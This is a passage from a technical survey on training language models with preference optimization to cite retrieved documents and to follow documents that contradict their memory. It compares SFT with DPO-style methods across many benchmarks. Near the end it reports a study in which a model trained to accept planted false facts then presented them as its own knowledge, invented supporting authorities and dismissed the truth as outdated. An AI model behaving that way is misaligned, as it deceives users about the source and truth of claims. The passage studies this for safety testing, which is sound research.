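The most common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response, which directly trains the model to keep that response probable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this term a weight of 0.2. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) uses the same weight and calls the term crucial for performance. In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT loss prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. That filter would be hard to apply to citation pairs, because the two responses in each pair are similar by design.

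Li and colleagues use a related technique called replay. At fixed intervals during preference training, they add the SFT loss on examples from the earlier SFT stage to reduce overfitting and keep the text from degrading. Replay protects the general ability to write cited answers, but it doesn't directly support the chosen sentence in any given pair. Li and colleagues report no run without replay, so its contribution is unknown.

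D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed the loss itself. One of their "anchored" losses is

$$-\sigma(\beta\rho(y_w)) + \sigma(\beta\rho(y_l)),$$

which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately, instead of only widening the gap. Another version pushes both down, for cases where the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones. The second case may apply to anyone who trains a 2026 model on PA-RAG's data, since ChatGPT-3.5 wrote many of the chosen responses. In their tests, an anchored loss did best on all four datasets, but none of those tests measured citations.

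Leaving some tokens out of the loss can also help. The developers of Llama 3 excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, because they appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at once. When these tokens were included, models sometimes repeated themselves or stopped abruptly. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and excludes tokens that are common across the training responses. This could harm training on citation pairs, where brackets and low document numbers are among the most common tokens and may be the only difference between the two responses.

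Displacement is easier to detect in citations than in most text because the model has only a few options at each citation. Whichever remedy a developer chooses, they can use a few hundred held-out pairs to measure the probabilities of the correct citation, the rejected one, the other documents and no citation at every checkpoint. If the correct citation becomes less probable while the loss is still falling, the developer should stop training or sample new pairs from the current model.

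## What preference optimization adds to supervised fine-tuning

Most of the models described so far learned to write cited answers through SFT before preference training. Preference training takes considerable extra work, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the model.

The preference stage usually adds 3 to 7 points of citation F1, after a much larger gain from SFT. The table below collects the direct comparisons, mostly from studies already discussed. Two studies have not yet been discussed. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained models for context faithfulness, and *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) compares training methods on questions about the European Union's financial regulations.

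| Study | Starting model | Test | Judge | Before | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ASQA | TRUE | 25.7 | 72.8 | 77.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | ASQA | TRUE | 19.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | ASQA | TRUE | 50.9 | 74.2 | 80.9 |
| A3 | Llama-2-7B | ASQA | TRUE | – | 72.5 | 78.3 |
| Song and colleagues | nine models | ASQA | TRUE | – | 75.1 | 78.1 |
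| Song and colleagues | nine models | QAMPARI | TRUE | – | 41.3 | 48.5 |
| Song and colleagues | nine models | ELI5 | TRUE | – | 39.3 | 43.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-13B after SFT | ASQA | TRUE | 63.5 | 61.4 | 71.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-13B after SFT | ELI5 | TRUE | 18.2 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LongCite-8B | HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 64.1 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| *FinRegQA-EU* | untuned baseline | EU financial rules | fixed rule | 24.5 | 18.1 | 22.9 |
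| Bi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ConFiQA | text matching | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |

All scores are citation F1, from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of answers that followed the document. The scores for Song and colleagues are averages over nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. LongCite-8B and the Llama-2-13B model of Li and colleagues had already had SFT on cited answers, so their SFT scores show the effect of a second round of SFT.

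### How much each stage contributed

In PA-RAG, SFT raised Llama-2-7B's citation F1 on ASQA by 47.1 points, and three stages of DPO added another 4.4. SFT therefore accounted for 91% of the total gain, compared with 90% for Llama-2-13B and 77% for Llama-3-8B, which cited much better before training. Most of DPO's gain for Llama-2-7B came from the citation pairs. The earlier informativeness and robustness stages raised F1 only from 72.8 to 73.4.

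The pattern was different for completeness, the share of expected short answers that a model's responses include. Llama-2-7B's completeness rose from 35.6% to 38.0% with SFT and to 46.2% after DPO, so DPO accounted for 78% of the total gain. DPO accounted for 69% of the gain for Llama-3-8B but only 43% for Llama-2-13B, which had included fewer of the expected answers than Llama-2-7B before training.

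In SelfCite's version without human annotations, SFT again accounted for about nine tenths of the gain, this time in citation F1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average F1 rose from 19.7 with prompting to 65.7 after SFT on automatically labelled examples, then to 69.9 after SimPO.

These shares depend partly on the order of training. Because SFT came first, its share includes everything that either method could have taught, including the citation format. The stage-by-stage results in PA-RAG do not show what DPO can do alone, because they do not include a test of DPO on a model that had not been through SFT.

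The starting model also matters. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on their chosen responses, its Trust-Score on ASQA rose from 65.9 to 72.1 without any preference training. The best of the nine smaller models reached 70.1 after DPO. A developer who can fine-tune a more capable model may gain more from that than from adding a preference stage to a weaker one.

### The same good responses, with and without the bad ones

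A stage-by-stage comparison can't separate the effect of the rejected responses from that of extra training. Chuang and colleagues came closer to isolating the rejected responses' effect by training two versions of LongCite-8B. They trained one with SFT on responses containing the best-scoring citation lists, and the other with SimPO on pairs that matched those responses with the model's original ones.

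| HotpotQA | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Best sampled list, no training | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| SFT on the best lists | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 98.7 |
| SimPO on best lists and originals | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

SFT produced almost all of the improvement in recall, but precision improved only with SimPO. This is plausible because rejected lists can contain useless citations, which the model learns to leave out. Length balancing may have strengthened the effect, since it added random nearby citations to some rejected lists.

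The SFT model's F1 was also close to that of the best sampled lists, the kind of output it had learned to imitate. The SimPO model scored higher than those lists. This is possible in principle because a model that learns the direction from a worse response to a better one can continue past the better one. However, the improvement over the best lists was mainly on HotpotQA. Over all five tasks in the benchmark, SimPO averaged 77.9, compared with 77.5 for selecting the best list.

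Chuang and colleagues report the SFT version only for HotpotQA, the task where SimPO improved most over LongCite-8B. SimPO's 3.1-point advantage over SFT may therefore be smaller on the other four tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test of completeness. Starting from Llama-2-7B after its first round of SFT, they trained two versions on the informativeness data and then the robustness data. They used SFT on only the chosen responses for one version and DPO on the preference pairs for the other. On the informativeness data, SFT increased the share of expected short answers by less than one point on each of four question sets, while DPO increased it by 3.1 to 6.0 points. On the robustness data, SFT then lowered the share by 6.5 to 7.8 points, leaving the model worse than at the start, while DPO raised it by a further 0.3 to 2.9 points.

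More SFT helped only a little because the model had just trained on responses made in the same way as the chosen ones. Most of the new information was in the rejected responses, which SFT does not use. The cause of the later drop is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what a model learned from an earlier one. But DPO on the robustness pairs alone had also made answers less complete, so this data can make answers worse under either loss. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was ten times higher for the first round of SFT than for these DPO stages. The paper does not give the rate for the additional SFT runs, but if Wu and colleagues kept the higher one, forgetting would have been more likely.

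The widest comparison is in Trust-Align, where Song and colleagues used the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for DPO. DPO had the higher Trust-Score in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset and the lower score in the other. Its average advantage was 2.6 points. In the 26 combinations where DPO scored higher, the advantage ranged from 0.04 points for Llama-3-8B on ELI5 to 6.7 for Llama-3.2-3B on ASQA. Averaged over all 27 combinations, DPO was 4.8 points higher on citation F1, 2.3 on answer correctness and 0.6 on the refusal score.

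Such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all nine models had the same training data and judge, so any bias would affect every comparison. Song and colleagues also do not say whether DPO started from the original models or the SFT models. If it started from the SFT models, the DPO models trained for longer. The advantage over SFT also depended on the preference loss. For Llama-3-8B on ASQA, it was 2.8 points with DPO but only 0.5 with SimPO.

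### Where SFT did better

SFT had a higher Trust-Score than DPO only for Llama-3.2-1B on ASQA (60.9 against 58.9). DPO improved that model's citations by more than 6 points, but the model answered only 42% of the questions, down from 64% after SFT. DPO also lowered citation F1 in two cases, both on ASQA, by 5.1 points for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 4.3 points for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while their answer correctness rose by 11.9 and 8.5 points. All three exceptions involve very small models, for which improving several abilities at once may be difficult.

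In PA-RAG, WebQuestions was the exception. On that dataset, Llama-2-7B had a citation recall of 80.8 after SFT on the chosen responses alone, compared with 79.4 after the full sequence of SFT and DPO. F1 was also slightly higher after SFT alone, at 79.2 against 78.8. But the SFT-only model included only 39.1% of the expected short answers, compared with 48.4% for the fully trained model.

Li and colleagues found a much larger exception when they trained Llama-2-13B on only the good sentences from APO's pairs. On ELI5, this SFT raised citation F1 from 18.2 to 32.5, compared with 25.2 for statement-level DPO. The paper nevertheless describes all the preference methods as improvements over the SFT baseline. SFT also lowered the share of expected claims that appeared in the answers from 13.0% to 10.6%, while the IPO version raised it to 13.5%. One explanation is that the SFT model wrote simpler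 answers that were easier to support. Comparing answer lengths would help to test this.

On ASQA, the same SFT lowered citation precision from 62.1 to 56.8 and the share of expected short answers from 36.6% to 29.0%. The lack of replay may have contributed, since Li and colleagues mention using replay only in preference training.

### A baseline that hardly changed

Bi and colleagues report the largest advantage for preference training in the table. On the simplest questions in ConFiQA, SFT on answers that follow the document raised Llama-2-7B's score by 1.7 points, and DPO raised it by 30.8. Qwen2-7B scored 24.0% before training, 24.8% after SFT and 74.3% after DPO. They conclude that models trained with SFT fail to generalize the aim of following the document, and that comparing pairs of answers teaches it more reliably.

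But SFT had suspiciously little effect. Across four models and four sets of questions, it changed the share of answers that followed the document by at most 2.1 points. Three of those sets come from the same benchmark as the training data, so they should have required little generalization. The training answers also followed fixed templates, and fine-tuning on such uniform text normally changes a model's answers visibly.

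A more likely explanation is that the SFT run was too short or its learning rate too low. DPO often uses a much lower rate than SFT, so reusing DPO's settings for SFT could leave a model almost unchanged. Bi and colleagues describe the format of the SFT data but give no training settings for this baseline. Measuring the SFT loss on held-out examples would show whether the model had learned anything from the chosen answers. Without that check, the 29-point difference is weak evidence that DPO is the better method.

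### Results from 2026

*FinRegQA-EU* compared SFT, DPO, GRPO and Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrongly labelled pairs. The ranking depended on the scoring method. Language models acting as judges gave SFT the highest overall score, almost entirely because of its citations. A fixed rule for scoring the citations put SFT last, with an F1 of 18.1, compared with 22.9 for DPO and GRPO. The SFT model wrote longer answers with many more citations, and the judges apparently treated a dense list of references as a sign of good grounding.

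On the rule-based score, every trained model fell below the untrained baseline's F1 of 24.5. Comparing only SFT with DPO would have shown DPO 4.8 points ahead, but not that both had made the citations worse.

*RAC* reports a more favorable result for clarifying questions in search. GPT-4 compared questions from the SFT and DPO versions for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. It chose the DPO version more often than the SFT version on every dataset, sometimes more than twice as often, but judged a large share of the comparisons to be ties. According to the paper, SFT is already a strong baseline and DPO helps mainly in harder cases.

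Preference training can also make a model less faithful if the preference pairs reward something else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares the SFT and DPO checkpoints of two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, whose DPO stage was designed for general alignment, not citations. In question answering, the paper's faithfulness gap (larger is worse) grew after DPO from 13.0 to 35.1 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 and from 3.8 to 14.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3. It shrank from 26.3 to 23.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3.

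Released chat models have often already been through general preference training, so these results suggest that they may be less faithful to retrieved documents than the SFT checkpoints they came from. Where both are available, it is worth testing both as starting models before adding any citation training.

### Why rejected responses could help

The clearest reason, already mentioned, is that a pair identifies the mistake. Suppose a model is about to cite a source for a statement that only document C supports. Before it chooses a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token $k$, and a function called softmax turns these scores $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$. SFT increases $\log p_C$. The effect on each score is

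$$\frac{\partial \log p_C}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=C] - p_k,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=C]$ is 1 for the correct citation and 0 for everything else. SFT therefore does push down wrong citations, but only in proportion to the probability they already have.

For a pair that prefers C to B after the same text, DPO increases the difference between the two log probabilities. The effect on each score is then

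$$\frac{\partial (\log p_C - \log p_B)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=C] - \mathbf{1}[k=B],$$

multiplied by β and by the weight of the pair. The table applies both formulas to an example, leaving out that multiplier.

| Next step | Probability | Push from SFT | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite C (correct) | 0.90 | +0.10 | +1 |
| Cite B (wrong) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −1 |
| Cite A (wrong) | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
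| Cite nothing | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) barely affects B, because the model seldom chooses it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pushes B down as strongly as it pushes C up, however rare the mistake is. But DPO teaches the model nothing directly about A or about leaving out the citation, so the preference pairs have to cover those errors separately.

SFT also trains on every token in the response. If 5 of 100 tokens are citations, the other 95 still contribute to the loss, even when the model already writes them well. By contrast, the two responses in SelfCite's preference pairs differ mostly in their citations.

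Preference training also tolerates imperfect examples better. SFT trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including any mistakes in it, while DPO only requires the chosen response to be better than the rejected one. This may help explain the ASQA results in APO, where the model being trained had written the good sentences itself and nobody had checked them. Training the model to imitate those sentences made it worse, but training it to prefer them to deliberately bad sentences made it better.

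Preference optimization doesn't help if the rejected responses are unsuitable. When Chuang and colleagues used randomly shifted citations as the rejected responses, the model ended up far worse than before training, whereas SFT on the best citation lists improved it. A developer who can't obtain realistic mistakes is therefore better off with SFT.

### What a fair comparison needs

The SFT and preference-optimized versions should start from the same checkpoint and use the same questions and documents. The SFT version should train on exactly the chosen responses from the preference pairs. If the preference-optimized version has already been through SFT, the SFT version needs that same SFT before it trains on the chosen responses. PA-RAG's test on informativeness and robustness meets these conditions, but its stage-by-stage results do not.

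A comparison of SFT and DPO should also give both methods similar amounts of computation. Training on a sequence takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. If a forward pass on one response is one unit, an SFT example takes about three units. A DPO pair takes about eight, with six for training on two responses of similar length and two for running the reference model on them. With equal computation, SFT could make between two and three passes over the data for each pass of DPO. More passes might help SFT or make it overfit, so the fairest approach is to use held-out questions to choose the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each method.

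The model that judges the results should not also have helped build the training data, as TRUE did in A3, PA-RAG and Trust-Align. APO and SelfCite used different models for labelling the data and scoring the results. Both also started supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization from the same model and used the same good responses for each. However, neither matched the amount of computation, and replay may have given APO's preference methods an advantage. Preference optimization scored 9.8 points higher than supervised fine-tuning in APO on ASQA and 3.1 points higher in SelfCite on HotpotQA, but 7.3 points lower in APO on ELI5.

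Citation scores also need to appear alongside completeness and refusal rates. Otherwise, a method could score best because its outputs contain less information, as may have happened with SFT on ELI5.

Finally, the comparison needs enough questions and repeated runs to detect a difference of a few points. ASQA has 948 test questions. If individual response scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average has a standard error of 35/√948, or about 1.1 points. The difference between two models with independent errors then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 3-point advantage is slightly less than two standard errors. Comparing the models question by question usually makes the estimate more precise, but it does not account for variation between training runs, so each method needs at least three training runs with different random seeds.

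## Training a model to follow documents that contradict what it remembers

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the documents disagree with a model's parametric knowledge, as with the two heights of the Eiffel Tower. The model's memory is right in that example, but users often need the document's answer. A current price list is newer than the model's training data. A summary of a patient's notes should include the symptoms the patient reported, even if they don't fit the diagnosis. Someone may also want to reason from an assumption, for instance that a company has moved its headquarters abroad. A model that answers from memory in these cases is of little use, and any document it cites contradicts its answer.

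Bi and colleagues designed Context-DPO to make models follow a document when it contradicts what they remember. They also built ConFiQA, a benchmark that supplies both the training pairs and the test questions.

### How ConFiQA creates a conflict

To create a conflict, Bi and colleagues needed facts that the model remembered. They started with the subjects of the most visited Wikipedia pages and collected 30,295 facts about them from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom).

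GPT-4 first writes a description of the subject in about 100 words, including the true fact. A program then replaces the fact's object, including its aliases and related word forms, with another of the same type. The replacement comes second because a model asked to write about a false fact might leave it out or contradict it.

ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. Questions in the first part, QA, are about one altered fact. Questions in the other two require a chain of two to four facts. One fact in the chain is false in MR (multi-hop reasoning), and all of them are false in MC (multi-conflicts).

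One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the documents, Moore is American and the American head of state is Željko Komšić. Komšić is therefore the faithful answer, and the paper calls Charles III the stubborn answer. A model that took Moore's citizenship from the documents but the president from memory would have answered Joe Biden in 2024, which is neither faithful nor stubborn.

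The replacement can leave obvious errors in the text. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the program changed India to the United States but left the film in Hindi and its hero in Mumbai. It also produced the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because it matched the word "in" to India's country code. A careful reader would distrust this passage, so a model that doesn't follow it may still have taken it into account.

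Bi and colleagues use four metrics:

- $P_c$ is the share of responses that give the document's answer without negating it or adding the original one.
- $P_o$ is the share that give the original, true answer.
- $M_R = P_o/(P_c+P_o)$ measures reluctance to change the answer.
- Exact match is the share that consist of the document's answer and nothing else.

Exact match depends heavily on format. Before training, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer to 61.5% of the QA questions but matched it exactly on only 0.5%.

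### Results of training on faithful and stubborn answers

For each pair, a program uses fixed templates to turn the facts into sentences. In the Moore example, the chosen response goes from his American citizenship to Komšić, and the rejected one goes from his British citizenship to Charles III. Because both responses use the same templates, they can't be told apart as chosen or rejected by their style. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

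The table compares Context-DPO with a prompt that needs no training. The prompt presents the document as a statement by a man called Bob and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion. Each cell gives the percentage of responses that contain the document's answer for the original model, the model with the Bob prompt, and the model after Context-DPO. The Natural Questions test uses documents edited to support a different answer.

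| Model | QA | MR | MC | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 77.3 / 92.3 | 45.4 / 52.0 / 54.3 | 38.8 / 50.7 / 52.7 | 50.8 / 77.8 / 88.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 32.7 / 69.7 | 30.6 / 24.0 / 54.6 | 21.7 / 13.0 / 48.9 | 60.7 / 87.4 / 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 60.3 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.0 / 48.7 | 14.1 / 26.7 / 46.7 | 54.5 / 85.0 / 94.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 58.0 / 74.3 | 21.7 / 43.3 / 61.2 | 10.0 / 31.0 / 54.9 | 54.8 / 87.0 / 92.5 |

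Context-DPO had the highest score in every case. On Natural Questions, however, the Bob prompt achieved about three quarters of the average gain without any training. The prompt was much less reliable on ConFiQA, where it lowered all three of Llama-3-8B's scores.

The ConFiQA scores may overstate how well the training generalizes. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 18,000 training examples for Context-DPO in a later comparison, which is the size of the whole benchmark. It marks Context-DPO's ConFiQA results as scores on data the model had already seen.

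Natural Questions is the better test of generalization, but its scoring is more lenient, because a response that contains the document's answer counts as correct even if it also contains the original one. Before training, 60.7% of Llama-3-8B's responses contained the document's answer and 69.5% contained the original one, so at least 30% contained both. After training, only 8.5% contained the original answer.

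The effect also extended beyond retrieved passages to assumptions that a user states. In one example, the user asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen, then states that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada, so the expected answer is Ottawa. With five worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy on such questions rose from 58.4% to 82.3% after Context-DPO.

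### Whether stronger models follow documents less

In the 2024 experiments, more advanced models did worse. Llama-2-7B followed the document on 61.5% of the QA questions, Llama-3-8B on 35.8%, GPT-4 on 32.6% and GPT-4o on 12.1%. GPT-4o scored 1.6% on MC. Bi and colleagues suggest that better training makes models more confident in their parametric knowledge, but say the trend needs more testing.

A later study did not closely reproduce the figure for GPT-4o. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, measured 52.2% for GPT-4o on QA and 30.3% on MC. Llama-3-8B also scored about twice as high on QA as in the original paper. Si and colleagues counted any response containing the document's answer, while $P_c$ excludes those that also mention the true answer. A response that gives the document's answer and then corrects it would therefore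 pass the newer test but fail the older one. The prompts may also have differed.

The next table gives some of their results from May 2025. The ConFiQA column averages that benchmark's three parts. FaithEval consists of multiple-choice questions whose accompanying text supports a false answer.

| Model | ConFiQA | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 47.5 |
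| OpenAI o1 | 57.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.0 | 56.1 |

The two small models beat GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, beat both small models. Size had no consistent effect within the Qwen-2.5 family either. On ConFiQA, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 47.3%, the 32-billion version 66.4% and the 72-billion version 52.3%.

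The 2026 studies test newer models on other tasks, and their results vary by task. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, models summarize documents that differ only in whether the main claim agrees with what the model treats as true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported opposing claims faithfully in 66.7% of cases, 32.3 percentage points below its rate for agreeing claims. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion version, which fits the trend from 2024. But many of these documents contain misinformation about health or social groups, and Claude often openly refused to summarize them. On the safety topics, it refused 46.6% of the opposing documents and reversed the claim without saying so in only 1.3%.

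Newer models showed little trouble with altered facts when they only had to put data into words. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a judge model, Kimi K3, rated texts written from false data 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, so its size again depends on the judge.

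In problem-solving tasks, following a false hint is a mistake. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, added misleading hints to reasoning questions that models could solve without them. With the hints, GPT-5.5 got 10.5% of those questions wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 got 12.0% wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 12.9% wrong, compared with 26.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. But on the benchmark in *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resisted misleading context in 55.08% of cases, and every other frontier model did so in fewer than half. In that paper's tests of Qwen3 base models, larger models resisted less, and worked examples in the prompt were the main source of the misleading effect.

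Together, these results do not support a general rule that stronger models ignore documents. To find out whether a 2026 model needs training like Context-DPO, a developer has to test it on the intended task.

### Later methods and a disputed result

CANOE, the method of Si and colleagues, trains the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, instead of preference pairs. Only some of its 10,000 synthetic questions come with documents that contain false facts. The others come with true documents, require the model to combine facts, or come with several unrelated passages mixed together.

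The model writes a long answer and then a short one. A program rewards the short answer if it matches the expected one. To judge the long answer, the program replaces the document with that answer and checks whether the model can still get the short answer right. This rewards a long answer for containing the necessary fact, but it wouldn't detect an unsupported sentence added alongside that fact.

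CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 58.2% to 80.9% on ConFiQA and from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval. Si and colleagues also trained the model with Context-DPO, which raised the ConFiQA score to 72.9% but lowered the FaithEval score to 37.5%. This suggests Context-DPO may have taught the model to handle questions like those in ConFiQA rather than to follow documents in general.

Long and colleagues report a very different FaithEval score, 80.2%, for Llama-3-8B with Context-DPO. The two teams report similar scores for CANOE (74.6% and 71.4%), so a general difference in scoring probably does not explain the gap. They may have trained or prompted the Context-DPO model differently. It is therefore unclear whether Context-DPO raises or lowers FaithEval scores.

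CopyPasteLLM trains a model with DPO to prefer answers that reuse the document's wording. The pipeline produces six answers to each question, three of them by methods that encourage copying, and filters them for faithfulness, relevance and fluency. If the expected answer is known, the pipeline adds it to the best copied response and adds wrong answers to the other copied ones, so the model learns to reach the right conclusion as well as to copy.

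CopyPasteLLM brought Llama-3-8B to 92.8% on FaithEval with only 365 training questions, but 241 of them came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but their model had still been trained on the benchmark's format, which gave it an advantage over Context-DPO. The training also helped when the documents were true, raising average accuracy across three models from 90.26% to 95.73%.

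### What following a false document costs

Bi and colleagues conclude that Context-DPO does not harm a model's other abilities, and they recommend making such training standard practice. Their evidence comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Across four models and three scoring rules, no score changed by more than 2.2 points.

The models answered these questions without any document. The result shows that training did not erase much of what they knew, but it does not show whether they still use that knowledge when a document is wrong. Si and colleagues used a similar test, also without documents, to argue that CANOE preserves factual accuracy.

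Every altered document in ConFiQA is false, so the benchmark also shows how Context-DPO affects accuracy when the documents are wrong. On QA, it reduced Llama-3-8B's share of true answers from 44.3% to 12.7%. This is scored as an improvement on the benchmark, but it makes the model much worse for users who want true answers.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are right. Consider only questions on which the document and the model's memory disagree and exactly one of them is correct. Let $q$ be the share on which the document is correct. The model's accuracy is then

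$$q\,P_c + (1-q)\,P_o.$$

For Llama-3-8B on QA, training raised $P_c$ from 0.358 to 0.697 and lowered $P_o$ from 0.443 to 0.127. The change in accuracy is

$$0.339\,q - 0.316\,(1-q),$$

which is positive when $q$ is above about 0.48. If the documents are right in 90% of conflicts, accuracy rises by 27 points. If they are right in only 20%, it falls by 18.5 points. The calculation assumes that the model treats true and false documents alike. Context-DPO gives it no reason to do otherwise, since the chosen response agrees with the document in every pair.

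*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ConFiQA in the opposite way, treating the real-world answer as correct. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly only from memory, the model was right 17.5% of the time when given the document. That figure is low partly because the researchers selected questions on which the document had led the model to a wrong answer.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often a false document misleads a model. It tests six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had special training in context faithfulness. The questions are multiple-choice and ask, for example, about a state's minimum wage on a given date. The false document gives a value that belongs to another date, place or person. The table covers only questions that the models answered correctly without a document.

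| Documents supplied | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|
| False document alone | 75.4% |
| True document about the wrong date, place or person, alone | 29.3% |
| False document with the correct one, average of both orders | 21.0% |
| False document first, then the correct one | 38.1% |
| Correct document first, then the false one | 3.9% |

Adding a correct document helped a great deal, but where it was placed mattered almost as much. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only documents that applied to the question and to abstain if none did. This reduced errors mainly by making the models abstain more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct document was present.

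Free-form answers show the same weakness. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions after reading a misleading passage. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of their responses and gave the correct one from memory in 4.3%. The rest contained some other wrong answer.

These models already accepted false documents readily, and neither study measured how much worse Context-DPO would make them. Ordinary search results provide a limited test because they are often noisy and may lack the answer. On four sets of questions answered using such results, Si and colleagues found that Context-DPO lowered average accuracy slightly, from 44.8% to 43.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.3% to 43.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method extensively in typical RAG systems.

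A related experiment indicates that a model trained to accept supplied facts can also accept new ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat any statement inside a special tag as true, for use in safety tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then measured how often the model acted on new false facts without attributing them to the prompt. The rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

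When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so the low starting rate doesn't mean that it resisted the facts. After training, the model sometimes presented the fact as its own knowledge, invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. This method is not DPO, and Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained the model not to name the source, whereas a cited answer names it. But 100 training facts, with a few hundred documents about each, were enough to make this model accept most of the new false facts in the test.

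Training a model to resist misleading context can also go too far. Sun and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3.2-3B resist misleading hints, but included no training pairs in which the added context was right. The model's accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%.

### Reporting a source without vouching for it

The case for following documents is strongest when the user has chosen them. A lawyer who asks what a contract contains needs its actual terms, even if they are unusual. If the model silently corrects an error in a source, the reader also can't notice it and judge the source accordingly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* distinguishes requests to report what a source contains from requests for advice, and calls for faithfulness only in the first kind. For example, if an article recommends drinking bleach, a summary should include the recommendation, but the model should warn a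 user who asks whether to drink bleach.

In many RAG systems, though, a search engine picks the documents, and the user has not chosen to rely on them and may never open them. If the model repeats a false statement from one, the citation makes the statement look verified, and an attribution checker will score it as fully supported. Models also seem to give such sources too much weight. Sun and colleagues found high error rates when the misleading text looked like an answer key, a retrieved document or lecture notes. Long and colleagues warn that their method can copy incorrect source material word for word.

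A response can avoid some of this conflict by reporting the document's claim and then openly disagreeing with it, as in "The 2019 document gives a height of 324 metres (B). The tower is now 330 metres tall." *Emergent Unfaithfulness* counts such a response as faithful if the disclaimer is clearly separate, but most measures used to train and test RAG models would penalize it. The response fails $P_c$ because it contains the original answer. Its second sentence has no citation, which halves citation recall. No supplied document supports that sentence either, so the response as a whole isn't grounded.

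Instructions can discourage these disclaimers too. When a prompt told Gemma-3 12B to report the source without adding any knowledge or opinion, its faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points, because it had often been faithful by restating the claim and adding a disclaimer. Changing the preference pairs worked better. In a separate experiment with a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers made faithful summaries of opposing sources the chosen responses, which reduced the gap between agreeing and opposing sources from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Context-DPO's pairs could include open disagreement in the same way, with the document's answer and a separate correction as the chosen response, but the scoring would also have to change.

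## Training a model to decide when its documents are wrong

Context-DPO trains a model to always prefer the answer in the document. A developer can instead train a model to prefer whichever answer is correct, whether it comes from the documents or from the model's memory. Given the 2019 document about the Eiffel Tower, this model should answer 330 metres even though the document gives 324.

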